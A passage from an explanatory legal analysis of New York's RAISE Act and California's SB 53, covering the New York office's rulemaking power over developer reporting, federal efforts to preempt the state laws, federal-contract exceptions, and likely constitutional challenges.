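DIGIT can change what developers must report. Section 1429 in the New York State Senate text authorises rules to implement the act. It also lets the office consider further reporting or publication requirements, including information after a critical safety incident and the transmission of safety frameworks. Morrison Foerster reads this as a power to impose such requirements. The clause would have almost no purpose if the office could only "consider" them, as a developer might argue.

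DIGIT could use the power to close some gaps in the statute. It might require developers to report stolen model weights before anyone is injured, or to explain the cause of an incident after their first short report. A large developer that failed to file such a report would probably face the penalties in section 1427, because the rule would make the report a document required under the act. DIGIT could hardly use the same clause to require yearly audits, because the clause covers information, not outside inspection.

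In California, only the Legislature can add new duties. Legislators removed a regulation-making power for the Attorney General in September 2025, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Cal OES can adopt rules that accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge the laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws that the department considered too burdensome. It also put some states' federal broadband money at risk. The order does not cancel SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because a president cannot override a state law by executive order alone. State law can be overridden, or preempted, by the Constitution, an act of Congress, or a rule that Congress has authorised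 an agency to make.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) might try to make such a rule. In September 2025, it suggested that it could use its regulatory authority against state AI laws. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed this (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). The FCC regulates communications such as telephone and broadcasting services, so it would struggle to explain why its authority covers a developer's tests for biological weapons risks.

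Congress could override the laws much more easily, but its attempts in 2025 failed. The House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July. Supporters later failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. In September 2026, Bonta and a bipartisan group of attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large AI developers itself. Congress had still not overridden either law when New York began registering developers that November.

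The effect of a federal law would depend on its wording. Congress could set a minimum and let states demand more, or it could forbid state rules on the same subject. SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", and if a court strikes down part of either state law, the rest remains in force. If Congress preempted only the state rules on incident reporting, developers would still have to publish frameworks and transparency reports.

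SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a defence contract prohibited a company from disclosing certain test results, the company could leave them out of its California report, but it could not use the contract to withhold other results. The RAISE Act has no such clause, although its redaction rule allows a company to redact information to protect national security.

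Accounts of Bonta's lawsuit mention no court challenge to SB 53. A challenger would have two obvious constitutional arguments. One is that a state may not regulate business elsewhere. Morrison Foerster observes that SB 53 may apply outside California because it is not limited to developers based there. However, a 2023 Supreme Court decision weakens this argument by upholding a California rule on pork that mostly affected farmers in other states.

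The other argument is that the laws compel speech, which the First Amendment restricts. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A developer could argue that its views on catastrophic risk are just as contested. The state would answer that it asks for facts about a company's tests and procedures, much as other laws require safety information about products. That answer is strong for a release date or a test result, but weaker for a framework in which the company must explain what it considers dangerous.
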